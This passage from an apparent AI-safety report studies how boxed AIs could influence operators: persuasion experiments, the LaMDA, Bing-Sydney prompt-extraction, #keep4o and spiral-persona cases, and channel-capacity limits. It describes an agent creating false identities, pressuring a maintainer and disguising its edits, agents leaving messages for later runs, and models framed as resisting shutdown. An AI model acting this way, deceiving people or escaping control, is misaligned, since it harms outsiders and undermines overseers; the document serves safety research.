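The AI wrote almost 300 words per message with hardly any delay, while the coached debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12. So the advantage seems to come largely from how much the AI can say in the time available, not from a rhetorical skill that humans lack.

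People were also poor at noticing when the AI was wrong. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether the person thought the AI had lied or made things up. People felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. An operator who scores an answer by how much she seems to have learned could therefore reward both equally.

### What remains after weeks or months

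Several of these teams later questioned the same people again. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) also did this in a preliminary test reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that praised it.

| Subject of the conversation | Time until follow-up | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Social media (Velez and colleagues) | 3 weeks | 0.10 of an initial 0.17 standard deviations |
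| Political issues, with GPT-4o (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | 1 month | 36% to 42% of the initial effect |
| Conspiracy theories (Costello and colleagues) | 2 months | The reduction in belief persisted |
| UK policies (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | 5 to 10 months | 1.9 of an initial 12.9 points |

The longest follow-up, in September 2026, reached 2,782 people from the comparison with expert persuaders. The AI's remaining effect was small but probably real, plausibly between 0.4 and 3.3 points. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's influence therefore faded a great deal, but no faster than the humans' influence.

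Persuasive effects do not seem to fade at a constant rate. If 40% of an effect survived each month, only 1% would be left after five months and practically nothing after ten. About 14% remained at the follow-up. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different models and different people, but it fits a pattern in which much of the change disappears early and a small part lasts. The reduction in conspiracy beliefs may have lasted better because those people had learned that the evidence favored one side, whereas people with a new political opinion keep hearing arguments for their old one.

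An operator who returns every month might not have time to lose the effect of her last visit. Suppose that each visit moves her by *e* points and that a share *r* of her accumulated shift survives until the next. Straight after a visit, her total shift approaches

e + e × r + e × r² + … = e / (1 − r)

If each visit adds a shift of 10 points and 40% of the accumulated shift remains by the next visit, the total levels off at about 17 points. This assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which nobody has tested. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question their 2026 experiments leave open.

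A short-lived belief can also lead someone to act. If the researcher orders the two drugs the morning after her visit, losing half her confidence by the following month makes little difference to the order.

### Why eight weeks of covert persuasion did so little

In most of these experiments, the researchers paid people to discuss a chosen topic with a model trying to persuade them. In their main experiment, Velez and colleagues tested how well a chatbot could persuade people in more ordinary use if its owner secretly told it to promote an opinion. They built their own assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

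For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of these people used an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. The assistant could raise the subject at most once per conversation, briefly, and only where it fitted naturally. The others used the same assistant without the instruction. At the end, the researchers assigned 632 of them to one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, and about four in five took part.

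Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion would have changed about 1% of votes, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would have changed about 21%. Both models had produced large shifts on the same subject in a separate test with open conversations, so a lack of persuasive ability does not explain the small covert effect.

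The first reason for the tenfold difference is that many people never received the message. The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to influence never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. When Velez and colleagues adjusted for how many people saw the assigned argument, the estimated effect doubled to 0.068.

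Time also mattered, because people answered the final questions immediately after the open conversation, but a covert mention might have come weeks earlier. Among people who had given the assistant an opening within the previous 24 hours, the adjusted effect was 0.14. Velez and colleagues caution against reading this figure as causal, because people's own behaviour determined who was in the group.

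The rest of the gap, from 0.14 to 0.36, probably reflects the difference between a passing remark and an argument. In a covert conversation, the sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one, where the person also had to discuss the subject. People whose earlier conversations had suggested more openings later had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

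The researcher's visit to the sealed room is more like the open conversation. She has come to hear the AI's case for a research plan, she spends two hours on it, and she may act on it the next day. The covert result is more relevant to an AI that tries to slip in something unrelated to her question, such as a favourable view of AI companies. It suggests that occasional remarks like this would have little effect, at least when the AI has to wait for a natural opening.

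People also noticed the covert persuasion to some extent. They rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were a little less willing to keep using it, although they did not use it less during the experiment. Velez and colleagues generated openly persuasive replies to the messages that had prompted covert ones, and scored both with a model that predicts users' preferences. The covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. An agent that seeks high ratings therefore has some reason to avoid openly persuading its operator on a subject she didn't raise.

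The experiment probably understates what a determined company could do, because the researchers kept the instruction restrained and did not train the models to persuade. On the other hand, they chose a subject on which few Americans have firm views, and paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. The participants also knew they might encounter persuasive material. Velez and colleagues planned a second survey four weeks later to see how long the effects lasted, but dropped it because the covert effect was so small.

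### From opinion to action

Changing someone's mind and getting them to act are different skills. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask 14,779 adults in the UK to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required going to another website and entering a name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

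The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second, it was 0.18. With so few combinations and strategies, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate correlation. But supplying facts about the issue, which was among the best strategies for changing opinions, was the worst of the eight for winning signatures. It still added 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies.

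Opinions also changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already did. Similarly, a boxed AI might hardly change what an already half-convinced researcher believes about the two drugs, but still get her to order them. A before-and-after questionnaire about her beliefs would then show little influence.

The comparison with expert persuaders had a similar result for donations. After a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues offered the same people a new bonus about four and a half months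 later and detected no effect from either.

In these experiments, people signed or donated within minutes of the conversation, while the opportunity was in front of them, and doing so required little of them. An operator usually acts later, somewhere else, and with colleagues who can object. Of these measurements, only the second donation resembles the operator's situation in timing, and it showed no effect.

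Phishing emails, which impersonate a trustworthy sender to get someone to click a link or reveal a password, have been used to test persuasion on people at work. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent harmless imitations to 7,741 employees of a German university. For some employees, small models running on the researchers' own machines searched public web pages about the person and wrote a tailored email, at a cost of about three cents each. These emails had a click rate of 10.0%, compared with 3.7% for a generic email written by an AI and 4.1% for one written by a human. Emails from a security researcher who spent seven minutes on each of 100 targets had a click rate of 24.2%.

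These figures may overstate the benefit of tailoring. Only people with public information online could receive a tailored email, and most people who got a general email had none. Czybik and colleagues also sent general emails to 600 people with public information, whose click rates ranged from 3.3% to 7.6% across groups. On average, tailored emails had less than twice the click rate of these general emails.

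Smaller studies found very different rates. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026), a study with 101 participants, found that 54% of recipients clicked on tailored emails written entirely by AI. The rate was the same for emails by human experts and 12% for ordinary scam emails. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) reported that AI-written emails compromised 11% of 108 older volunteers. The spread suggests that the rate depends heavily on the recipient and the setting, so no single figure can be applied to laboratory staff.

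A click is also a much smaller step than acting on advice from someone you trust. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studied a week of friendly text messages, modelled on scams that build trust before asking for money. Each of 22 participants chatted daily with one human and one AI, believing both were human. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of participants and the humans with 18%. Participants also reported trusting the AI more and sent it most of their messages.

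This is one of the few experiments in which an AI built a relationship before asking for something, but it is weak evidence about the size of the effect. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. The human partners recommended a puzzle game and the AI recommended a productivity tool, so some people may just have preferred the tool. The human partners were also university staff with six hours of training, not experienced swindlers.

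### Warned, trained and returning operators

Most persuasion experiments tested members of the public who had no particular reason to be on their guard. An operator of a boxed AI would know that it might mislead her, which should make her harder to persuade. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned some participants that developers or users can prompt AI models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, this short warning reduced the change in opinion by about 48%. Telling people which way the AI would argue did not help significantly more.

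Halving the effect is a good result for a warning of a few sentences, but half the effect remains. The warning may also have made people resist good arguments along with bad ones. That would be a problem for the researcher, who needs to accept the AI's plan if it is right. Orchinik and Rand say future work should look for ways to make people more discerning, not just more sceptical.

Training may protect staff less than employers hope. The university employees in the phishing experiment received a warning and training materials a week before the first emails, and they still clicked on one in ten of the tailored ones. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) followed more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation through ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months, and concluded that the two usual kinds of training,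 an annual course and exercises built around simulated attacks, were of limited value. This is only indirect evidence about operators, because spotting a false email among hundreds of real ones is a different task from examining a research plan for two hours.

Expert knowledge might protect an operator better than general training. In the comparison with expert persuaders, the AI's lead over humans was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The difference is modest, and the more knowledgeable group were members of the public who were better informed than average about a policy. None of these trials tested whether AI can persuade specialists about their own field, such as an oncologist about a tumour.

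There is little evidence about long contact either. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people ask a model for advice every day for five days. Some of the models had access to earlier conversations or to survey answers about the user. People with these personalised models differed from the rest in how they sought advice and shared information, which could matter for an operator who gradually tells an AI more about herself. But the study lasted only five days, and an operator might work with an AI for years.

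None of these studies followed trained specialists who knew the risks and worked privately for months with a model stronger than the ones tested. The persuasion experiments also gave the AI a position to argue for, whereas an agent like BoMAI would seek whatever earned a high score, which might or might not involve changing the operator's mind. Participants in those experiments had little chance to find out whether the AI had been right. The researcher can test the two drugs on cells in a dish before giving them to anyone, and no trial has measured how much of the AI's persuasion that kind of check would undo.

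## What people have carried out of conversations with AI

In ordinary life, people choose which AI to talk to, how long to keep talking and what to do afterwards. Some have done things that no persuasion trial has produced, such as finding a lawyer for a chatbot or campaigning to save one. These cases are more realistic than the trials but have no comparison group, so it is harder to tell what the AI contributed.

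A person can leave a conversation with a text, a belief or a motive to act for the AI. A text is an exact copy of something the AI produced, such as a printed plan or a saved transcript. The person carrying it needn't agree with it or understand it, and another AI can later read it word for word. A belief is less exact and tends to fade, but nobody can confiscate it when the person leaves. The cancer researcher who loses her printout may still think that the two drugs will work. A motive to act for the AI is a wish to protect it, promote its ideas or carry out its requests. Someone with this motive can work out how to do this alone, so the AI doesn't have to supply a plan. The devoted operators whom Wei Dai imagined would leave with such a motive.

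Someone who becomes convinced that a chatbot is suffering may also have a motive to help it, even if it never asked for help.

Every case could also be explained by people's own interests, loneliness or convictions, with the AI only giving them an occasion to act. Ideally, we would compare what each person did with what they would have done after talking to a different AI. That is impossible for past events, so we have to rely on rougher comparisons, such as how other people responded to the same system and what happened when a company changed or withdrew it. Even a clear result would show only that the AI affected what people did, not that it was trying to.

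### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation, began talking to the company's conversational model LaMDA in autumn 2021. BigDATAwire's *Google Suspends Senior Engineer After He Claims LaMDA is Sentient* (2022) reports that his job was to test it for hate speech, and Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022) adds that he looked for bias against particular religions. He became concerned when LaMDA began to produce statements about its rights and personhood.

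*LaMDA Comes Alive?* reported that Google engineer Blake Lemoine transcribed nine conversations with the chatbot LaMDA and submitted an argument that it was sentient. In one transcript, LaMDA said it was a person and that it feared being turned off. Lemoine also contacted the US House Judiciary Committee about what he considered Google's unethical conduct, and brought in a lawyer. He disputed the account of the lawyer, saying in Lodewick (2022), *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record*, that LaMDA had asked him to find an attorney and he had only introduced them.

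Google put Blake Lemoine on paid leave in June 2022 for breaching confidentiality. Just before he lost access to his account, he emailed about 200 colleagues on a machine learning mailing list with the subject line "LaMDA is sentient" and asked them to take good care of it while he was away. Nobody replied, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *The Google Engineer Who Thinks the Company's AI Has Come to Life*. Kahn (2022) reported in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* that nearly all AI researchers outside Google thought he was wrong.

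Millions of people could read what LaMDA had written, but few took up its cause. This fits the earlier point that an idea can persuade one person in a long private conversation and still not spread beyond it. It also favours the rival explanation, because other Google staff had used the same system without hiring a lawyer for it.

Lemoine brought his own convictions to the conversation. He was a Christian mystic who said publicly that his view of LaMDA's personhood rested on his religious beliefs. He was also unhappy with Google. In a post about his suspension, he compared himself to Margaret Mitchell and others whom Google had dismissed from its AI ethics group after they raised concerns, according to BusinessTech's *Google suspends engineer who claimed AI bot had become sentient*. In the transcript he released, he introduced the subject of sentience with a leading question, telling LaMDA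 he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient and asking whether that was true.

That question shows how a conversation's effect on a person could carry into later conversations with the same AI. Lemoine came back to LaMDA with a belief from earlier conversations that shaped what he asked next. A model that continues a dialogue plausibly will tend to agree with a premise like his, which would then have strengthened his belief.

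LaMDA probably didn't plan any of this. Google had trained it to give answers that human raters judged sensible, specific and interesting, and nothing in that training would have rewarded it for obtaining a lawyer months later. Its pleas for recognition were more likely a by-product of training it to be interesting. Lemoine might have done something similar without LaMDA, but he could hardly have defended a system that never produced such pleas.

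His unusual character is less reassuring than it might seem, because some of the people who use a widely used system will eventually be unusual too. If, for illustration, one employee in 1,000 were inclined to take up a chatbot's cause, a company where 2,000 people use the system would have about an 86% chance of having at least one.

### Bing and the posted transcripts

Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to early users in February 2023. The chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations, but it could search the web, where users were posting what it had written to them.

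Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, was one of several people who got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to disclose its confidential instructions, which gave its internal name as Sydney. He posted them on Twitter. When he later asked the chatbot what it knew about him, it searched for his name, found reports of what he had done, and called him a threat to its security. The chatbot had kept nothing from the first conversation, but the published reports of it changed the second.

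This required only that text leave the conversation. The chatbot didn't persuade von Hagen of anything, and he wasn't acting on its behalf, since the instructions he published told it to keep them secret. The rival explanation, that people posted transcripts because they were funny, alarming or good for the poster's reputation, is almost certainly right here. But this doesn't make the operator channel any less effective, because a transcript published to mock an AI reaches its later instances as reliably as one published in admiration.

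A transcript can also get back to AI models more slowly, through their training data. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, published a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot Sydney declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife, which he did not do. In 2024 he wrote that chatbots from other companies now tended to describe him with hostility, and suggested that they had absorbed the many articles about his encounter with Sydney. That is plausible, but he couldn't inspect the training data, and some of those chatbots could have found the same articles by searching.

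There is little reason to think that Bing's chatbot aimed at any of this. To use its readers as a memory, it would have had to write things for a later instance to find, and the published conversations are easier to explain as a model responding badly to long or hostile exchanges. Microsoft soon limited conversations to five questions each. Still, people chose to post the striking material, so the public record that later systems could read contained far more threats and declarations of love than ordinary answers about restaurants, even though no one intended to shape a future model.

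### The campaigns to keep GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users. The model had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). OpenAI also removed GPT-4o for most users. People began protesting within hours under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI brought the model back as an option within days.

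In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August. Of these, 402 (27%) expressed attachment to GPT-4o, often as a companion, 192 (13%) described relying on it for practical purposes such as work, and 93 did both. One user called the model a safe haven. Another, who had used it as a partner in a creative business, complained that losing it without notice was a serious blow.

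These people left their conversations with beliefs about what GPT-4o was and, in many cases, a motive to protect it. But that motive may not have come from anything the model did to them. Lai found that anger at losing the choice of model was an important part of the protest and helped turn private complaints into demands for users' rights. People have also organised against unwelcome changes at Twitter and Reddit, where they had no companion to defend. Comments collected in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) range from a Japanese user who had cried all morning to an English-speaking user who simply found GPT-5 worse at reasoning.

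The proportions may not hold for GPT-4o's users in general. Only 381 accounts wrote the posts, an average of almost four posts each, and people who post under a campaign's hashtag are unlikely to be typical. Some may also have exaggerated their grief. Wu collected a much larger set, 61,846 original posts from August 2025 to March 2026, and found a similar mixture of attachment, dissatisfaction with the replacement and objections to how OpenAI handled the change.

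The campaign affected later conversations more clearly than anything Lemoine did. It brought GPT-4o back for paying users for about six months. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the feedback had also "directly shaped GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2", including their personality and the options for making them warmer. Some of what users had liked about GPT-4o passed to its successors because those users asked for it.

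OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but more may have wanted to, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers after an earlier protest. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust", and more than 21,000 people signed a petition, as Small (2026) reported in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*. OpenAI still retired the model on the announced date. It was facing several wrongful death lawsuits that mentioned GPT-4o, which gave it a strong reason not to give way again.

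Some users tried to keep a version of GPT-4o without OpenAI's consent. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, described these efforts shortly before the model's retirement. Software developers could still use GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, but Wu notes that on 17 February they lost the version closest to the one in ChatGPT and were left with an older one from November 2024.

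*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its retirement, and that this makes their attachment a safety concern. GPT-4o's warmth earned approval within a conversation, approval encouraged attachment, and attached users resisted the model's removal. None of this requires GPT-4o to have wanted to survive. If companies keep the models that users fight for, they select for that effect on users, much as the developer in the gratitude example selected for the AI that did favours.

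This account is plausible, but Lai and Wu can't confirm it because they studied public posts, not the conversations that preceded them. To separate the model's influence from its users' existing loneliness, researchers would need to assign similar people to warmer or cooler models and see who joined a campaign when each model was withdrawn. They would also need the private transcripts to find out whether GPT-4o encouraged its own defence. Enough people cared about GPT-4o to change a company's plans for half a year, but we don't know how much of that feeling the model had created.

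### Personas that users copied

In the spring of 2025, some users began to post long messages on behalf of chatbot personas that they said had awakened. A persona is the character that a language model adopts in a conversation, with a name, a manner and apparent interests, and the same model can produce many. Adele Lopez (2025) traced the pattern in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* by reading through many Reddit accounts. The personas Lopez studied often wrote about spirals, recursion and their own awareness, so Lopez called them "Spiral Personas".

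In a typical case, a user reported in April that a persona had emerged, and posted its manifesto in May. The user then started a project with the AI, such as a website, a discussion group or a campaign for AI rights. By July, the AI was writing nearly everything posted under the user's name.

Two kinds of text kept the personas going. Lopez uses "seeds" for short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and "spores" for files that describe one persona so that it can resume in a new conversation. Users shared instructions for making spores, and moved personas from ChatGPT to other companies' models, often at the AI's suggestion. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half worked. Some manifestos were openly meant to get their ideas into the training data of future models.

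A user who believed the persona was a person had a reason to preserve its text, and the text reproduced the persona, which could then renew the belief. Users could also pass on text without that belief. In one exchange, two chatbots switched to base64, an encoding that looks like meaningless characters, and their users apparently kept copying the messages back and forth. Lopez assumed these users no longer knew what they were passing on.

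One commenter objected that the comparison with parasites ignored the users' own reasons. If users sincerely thought they were helping sentient beings in distress, posting strange texts for them was misguided altruism and not especially mysterious behavior. The commenter argued that describing Christianity purely as a text that gets its hosts to copy it would leave out that Christians think it is true. Another participant replied that the copying could be studied without considering the beliefs, since personas that claimed rights would spread whether or not the claims were correct. The first commenter answered that nobody could predict which texts would spread without asking why people choose to spread them.

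Lopez accepted that altruism and curiosity explained much of the behaviour, but thought many users were also moved by an inflated sense of their own importance, which the AI had encouraged. In Lopez's view, a relationship can be parasitic despite good intentions if it harms the person and spreads the persona. The disagreement is partly about the word "parasitic". Both sides agree that users acted willingly and that the beliefs they had formed affected their actions, but they differ over how much of the belief to attribute to the AI.

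Lopez found almost no cases that fitted the pattern before January 2025, then a sharp increase at the start of April, mostly among people using GPT-4o. The number of lonely people and mystics had not suddenly risen that month, so something about the product had probably changed. Lopez suspected an update of 27 March. The notorious update that made the model flatter users came too late to have started the increase, and so did the memory feature of 10 April, unless OpenAI had been testing it earlier. The pattern weakened in August, when GPT-4o was withdrawn.

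But GPT-4o seems to have influenced people who were already receptive. According to Lopez, the strongest predictors were psychedelic or heavy cannabis use, mental illness, neurodivergence or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism. The evidence is fairly weak, because Lopez chose cases by hand from people who posted publicly, and fashions in online communities can rise and fall quickly for other reasons.

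It is harder to say whether the personas aimed to spread. Lopez considered several possibilities, from an accidental pattern that got copied to a deliberate first attempt at takeover, and thought the accidental one most likely. Many users arrived at the same themes independently, and some were upset to find that their private revelations had apparently been stolen. This is a reason to suspect intention, but millions of conversations with the same model can easily produce the same themes without a shared plan.

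Copying can also favour texts that encourage copying, whatever the AI wants. Suppose that 200 people read a posted seed, 1% try it, half of those get a persona, and one in five of them posts a new seed. Each seed then produces, on average,

R = 200 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2

new seeds. Because R is below 1, the chain dies out, and each persona that arises without a seed leads to only 1 / (1 − R) = 1.25 posted seeds in total if its user posts one. If R rose above 1, the number could grow without any new spontaneous cases. The numbers are invented, but the decline after GPT-4o's withdrawal would make sense if R was below 1 and GPT-4o had been supplying most of the new cases.

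A real estimate would require a count, which Lopez didn't provide. A follow-up post, *Persona Parasitology*, discusses what the comparison with parasites would predict, but not how many personas there were. The closest large-scale measurements are of other things. Sharma and colleagues' figure of about one conversation in 1,300 covers every kind of severe risk of distorted belief, and comes from users of a different company's chatbot. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Most of those people presumably never copied a persona anywhere, so neither figure can replace the missing count.

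### Pressure on a software maintainer

In July 2026, a model tried to influence a stranger because it needed something from them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given AI agents a difficult cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. It left their internet access on and switched off some of the usual safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the real internet. Nine of those were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same figure.

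In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted a harmful change to a public software project, which a maintainer had to approve before the project would accept it. The model researched the maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press for approval. When someone publicly questioned the change, the model edited its earlier activity to look innocent. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

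The maintainer wasn't an operator, having had no part in the test, not rated the model and not chosen to talk to it. The model used text to try to create the false belief that several independent people supported the change, which didn't require the maintainer to be devoted to it. The attempt failed because of the maintainer's own judgement, so people's existing convictions can block an AI's influence as well as account for its apparent successes.

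AISI calls the deception "a by-product of pursuing the task", meaning that nobody had told the model to deceive. In this report's terms, the deception was instrumental, because the model needed the approval to proceed. This is the only one of the five cases in which researchers could read the system's reasoning and see the purpose of the influence.

Another possible explanation is that Mythos 5 mistook the people it was targeting for part of the test. It had described them as invented characters in the exercise, and if it believed this, the incident would reveal little about how it treats real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this by replaying the run from just before the harmful submission, with a simulator in place of the internet. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include facts indicating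 that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise.

When asked directly after about four such additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that continuing would be harmful and out of bounds. Yet when allowed to resume the task, it continued in every sample, even after 16 additions. Adding a section that explicitly ruled out an attack stopped it in 22 of 25 samples. Its reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants.

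An honest mistake therefore doesn't seem to explain the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it carry on. Five other models also frequently continued in situations where, when asked separately, they said that continuing would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 did not, but this may be partly because it more often suspected it was being tested. The replays in general have the same weakness, since a model may detect that the maintainer is simulated.

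Mythos 5 was trying to finish one exercise, and a person outside could help it do so before the exercise ended, so it did not need a long-term goal to behave this way. BoMAI's sealed room is meant to prevent this situation, and this supports the claim that the seal matters even for an agent whose only goal is its current task. The incident is much weaker evidence of what an agent would do to an operator who can no longer help it once she leaves.

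Text also passed between runs during the same test. One agent posted public messages that offered to collaborate with other agents on the exercise and explained how to reuse the accounts and materials it had left behind. Later agents found the messages and used them. The agents had internet access, so no person had to believe or carry anything. The first agent may not have cared about later runs. Several runs were in progress at once, so it may have been looking for help with its own.

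## Limiting how much information the operator takes out

A developer who can't predict what an operator will believe, or whom she will tell, can still limit how much the AI communicates to her. The developer treats the operator as a channel and limits its capacity, which is the most information it can carry, measured in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. A limit on bits doesn't depend on what the AI wants, so it restrains an agent with long-term goals as much as it restrains BoMAI.

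### How many outcomes an answer can select

Suppose the cancer researcher asks which of 16 drug pairs to test first, and the AI can reply only with a number from 1 to 16. Hold everything else fixed, including her state of mind and all the accidents of the following year. The year can then turn out in at most 16 ways, one for each reply, and in fewer if she would do the same thing after two of them. In general, an output of *k* bits has 2ᵏ possible values, so

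number of outcomes the AI can choose between ≤ 2ᵏ

With 16 replies, k = log₂ 16 = 4. Each extra bit doubles the number of outcomes.

The count of possible replies has to include every difference a person could notice. If the AI can choose one of 16 answers and also wait any whole number of seconds from 1 to 60, it has 16 × 60 = 960 distinguishable replies, which is 9.9 bits. The developer can remove the information carried by the delay by releasing every answer at a fixed time.

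Limiting capacity reduces the number of possible outcomes but doesn't limit how bad each one can be. One bit is enough to release the AI if the researcher has already decided to connect it to a network if it answers yes. When there are few possible outcomes, people can examine all of them in advance. They can ask what they would do after each of 16 replies, but 2¹⁰⁰ replies are too many to check.

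Computer security researchers call the information that escapes "leakage" and often measure it as a fall in uncertainty:

leakage = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here *X* is what the sender chose, *Y* is what an observer sees, and *H* is uncertainty in bits. For a boxed AI, *X* is its choice of reply and *Y* is whatever reaches the outside world. Capacity is the largest leakage that any way of choosing *X* could produce. If an AI has 16 possible replies, gives the same one 90% of the time, and spreads the rest evenly over the other 15, it leaks only about 0.86 bits per reply. A careful designer would still plan for the full capacity of 4 bits, because the AI could start choosing its replies differently.

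Random errors also reduce capacity. If a device reverses a yes-or-no answer one time in ten, the capacity drops from 1 bit to about 0.53 bits. But the researcher then gets a wrong answer one time in ten even from an honest AI, which is a large loss of reliability for removing about half a bit.

### The Orange Book's thresholds

The US Defense Department set numerical guidelines for leaks in its criteria for secure computers, known as the Orange Book. It published them in August 1983, according to *The Rainbow Books*, and reissued them in December 1985. One chapter, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, gives these thresholds, to which the last column adds the total for a two-hour visit:

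| Rate of the covert channel | Guidance | Total in two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100 bits a second | "High"; the system does not deserve to be called secure | Over 720,000 bits |
| Under 1 bit a second | Acceptable in most settings | Under 7,200 bits |
| Over 1 bit in ten seconds | Administrators should be able to audit its use where possible | Over 720 bits |

The first threshold was based on the speed of computer terminals, many of which then ran at about 100 bits a second. The second was a compromise, because slowing a covert channel often slows the computer for its legitimate users too, and removing every slow channel could be very expensive.

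These numbers don't transfer easily to a boxed AI. They concern the theft of secrets, where copying more usually does more harm, but a short piece of bad advice can do more harm than a long one. Even a slow channel can also pass a lot of information over time. At 1 bit a second, it passes about 31.5 million bits in a year, or nearly 4 megabytes. Finally, the thresholds apply only to covert channels, so the guideline would not restrict the conversation with the researcher, which is what Lampson called a legitimate channel.

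### What an hour of conversation leaves behind

In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated that information enters long-term memory at about 2 bits a second, whether people are looking at pictures, reading or listening to music. An hour's conversation would therefore leave the operator with

2 bits × 3,600 seconds = 7,200 bits

Although 7,200 bits is only 900 bytes, it can distinguish about 10²¹⁶⁷ outcomes, too many for anyone to review one by one. The researcher would leave her two-hour visit with 14,400 bits.

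Landauer thought the lifetime total he derived from his figure was accurate only to within a factor of ten or so, and the same margin would put the hour's conversation anywhere from 720 to 72,000 bits. The figure is also an estimate of what people ordinarily retain, as the title of Landauer (1988), *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*, makes clear. A security limit has to be based instead on the most that an operator could carry out if she tried.

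*One Minute Every Moment* reports that the memory champion Andrea Muzii memorised 630 digits within five minutes. A random digit carries log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, so Muzii took in roughly 2,100 bits at 7 bits a second, three and a half times Landauer's rate. Few operators could do the same, and contestants may soon forget the digits. But an AI could deliberately make information far more memorable to the researcher than a string of random digits.

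The same source puts the information rate of speech at about 39 bits a second. At Landauer's rate, a listener keeps about 5% of this, so the 7,200 bits equal about three minutes of speech. Some of those bits will also be about things the AI did not choose, such as the colour of the walls or the operator's own thoughts. So 7,200 bits is a reasonable guess at what a typical operator takes away from an hour, though an operator could take away more.

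If the operator leaves with a printout, the limits of her memory hardly matter. A page of 3,000 characters, each one of 95 keyboard symbols, can carry up to about 19,700 bits.

### Ten thousand short answers

A form with sixteen permitted answers passes 4 bits per episode, but over 10,000 episodes it passes 40,000 bits. By Landauer's estimate, the operator would remember that much from five and a half hours of conversation.

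The 40,000-bit total matters only if something coordinates the episodes. Suppose the AI used its 10,000 answers, each a choice among sixteen boxes, to spell out a harmful 5,000-byte program. Each answer would have to supply the next 4 bits of the program, so the AI would have to tick the box that matches those bits, whether or not it answers the question. BoMAI would lose score by doing this and gain nothing, because the program would be completed long after the episode ends.

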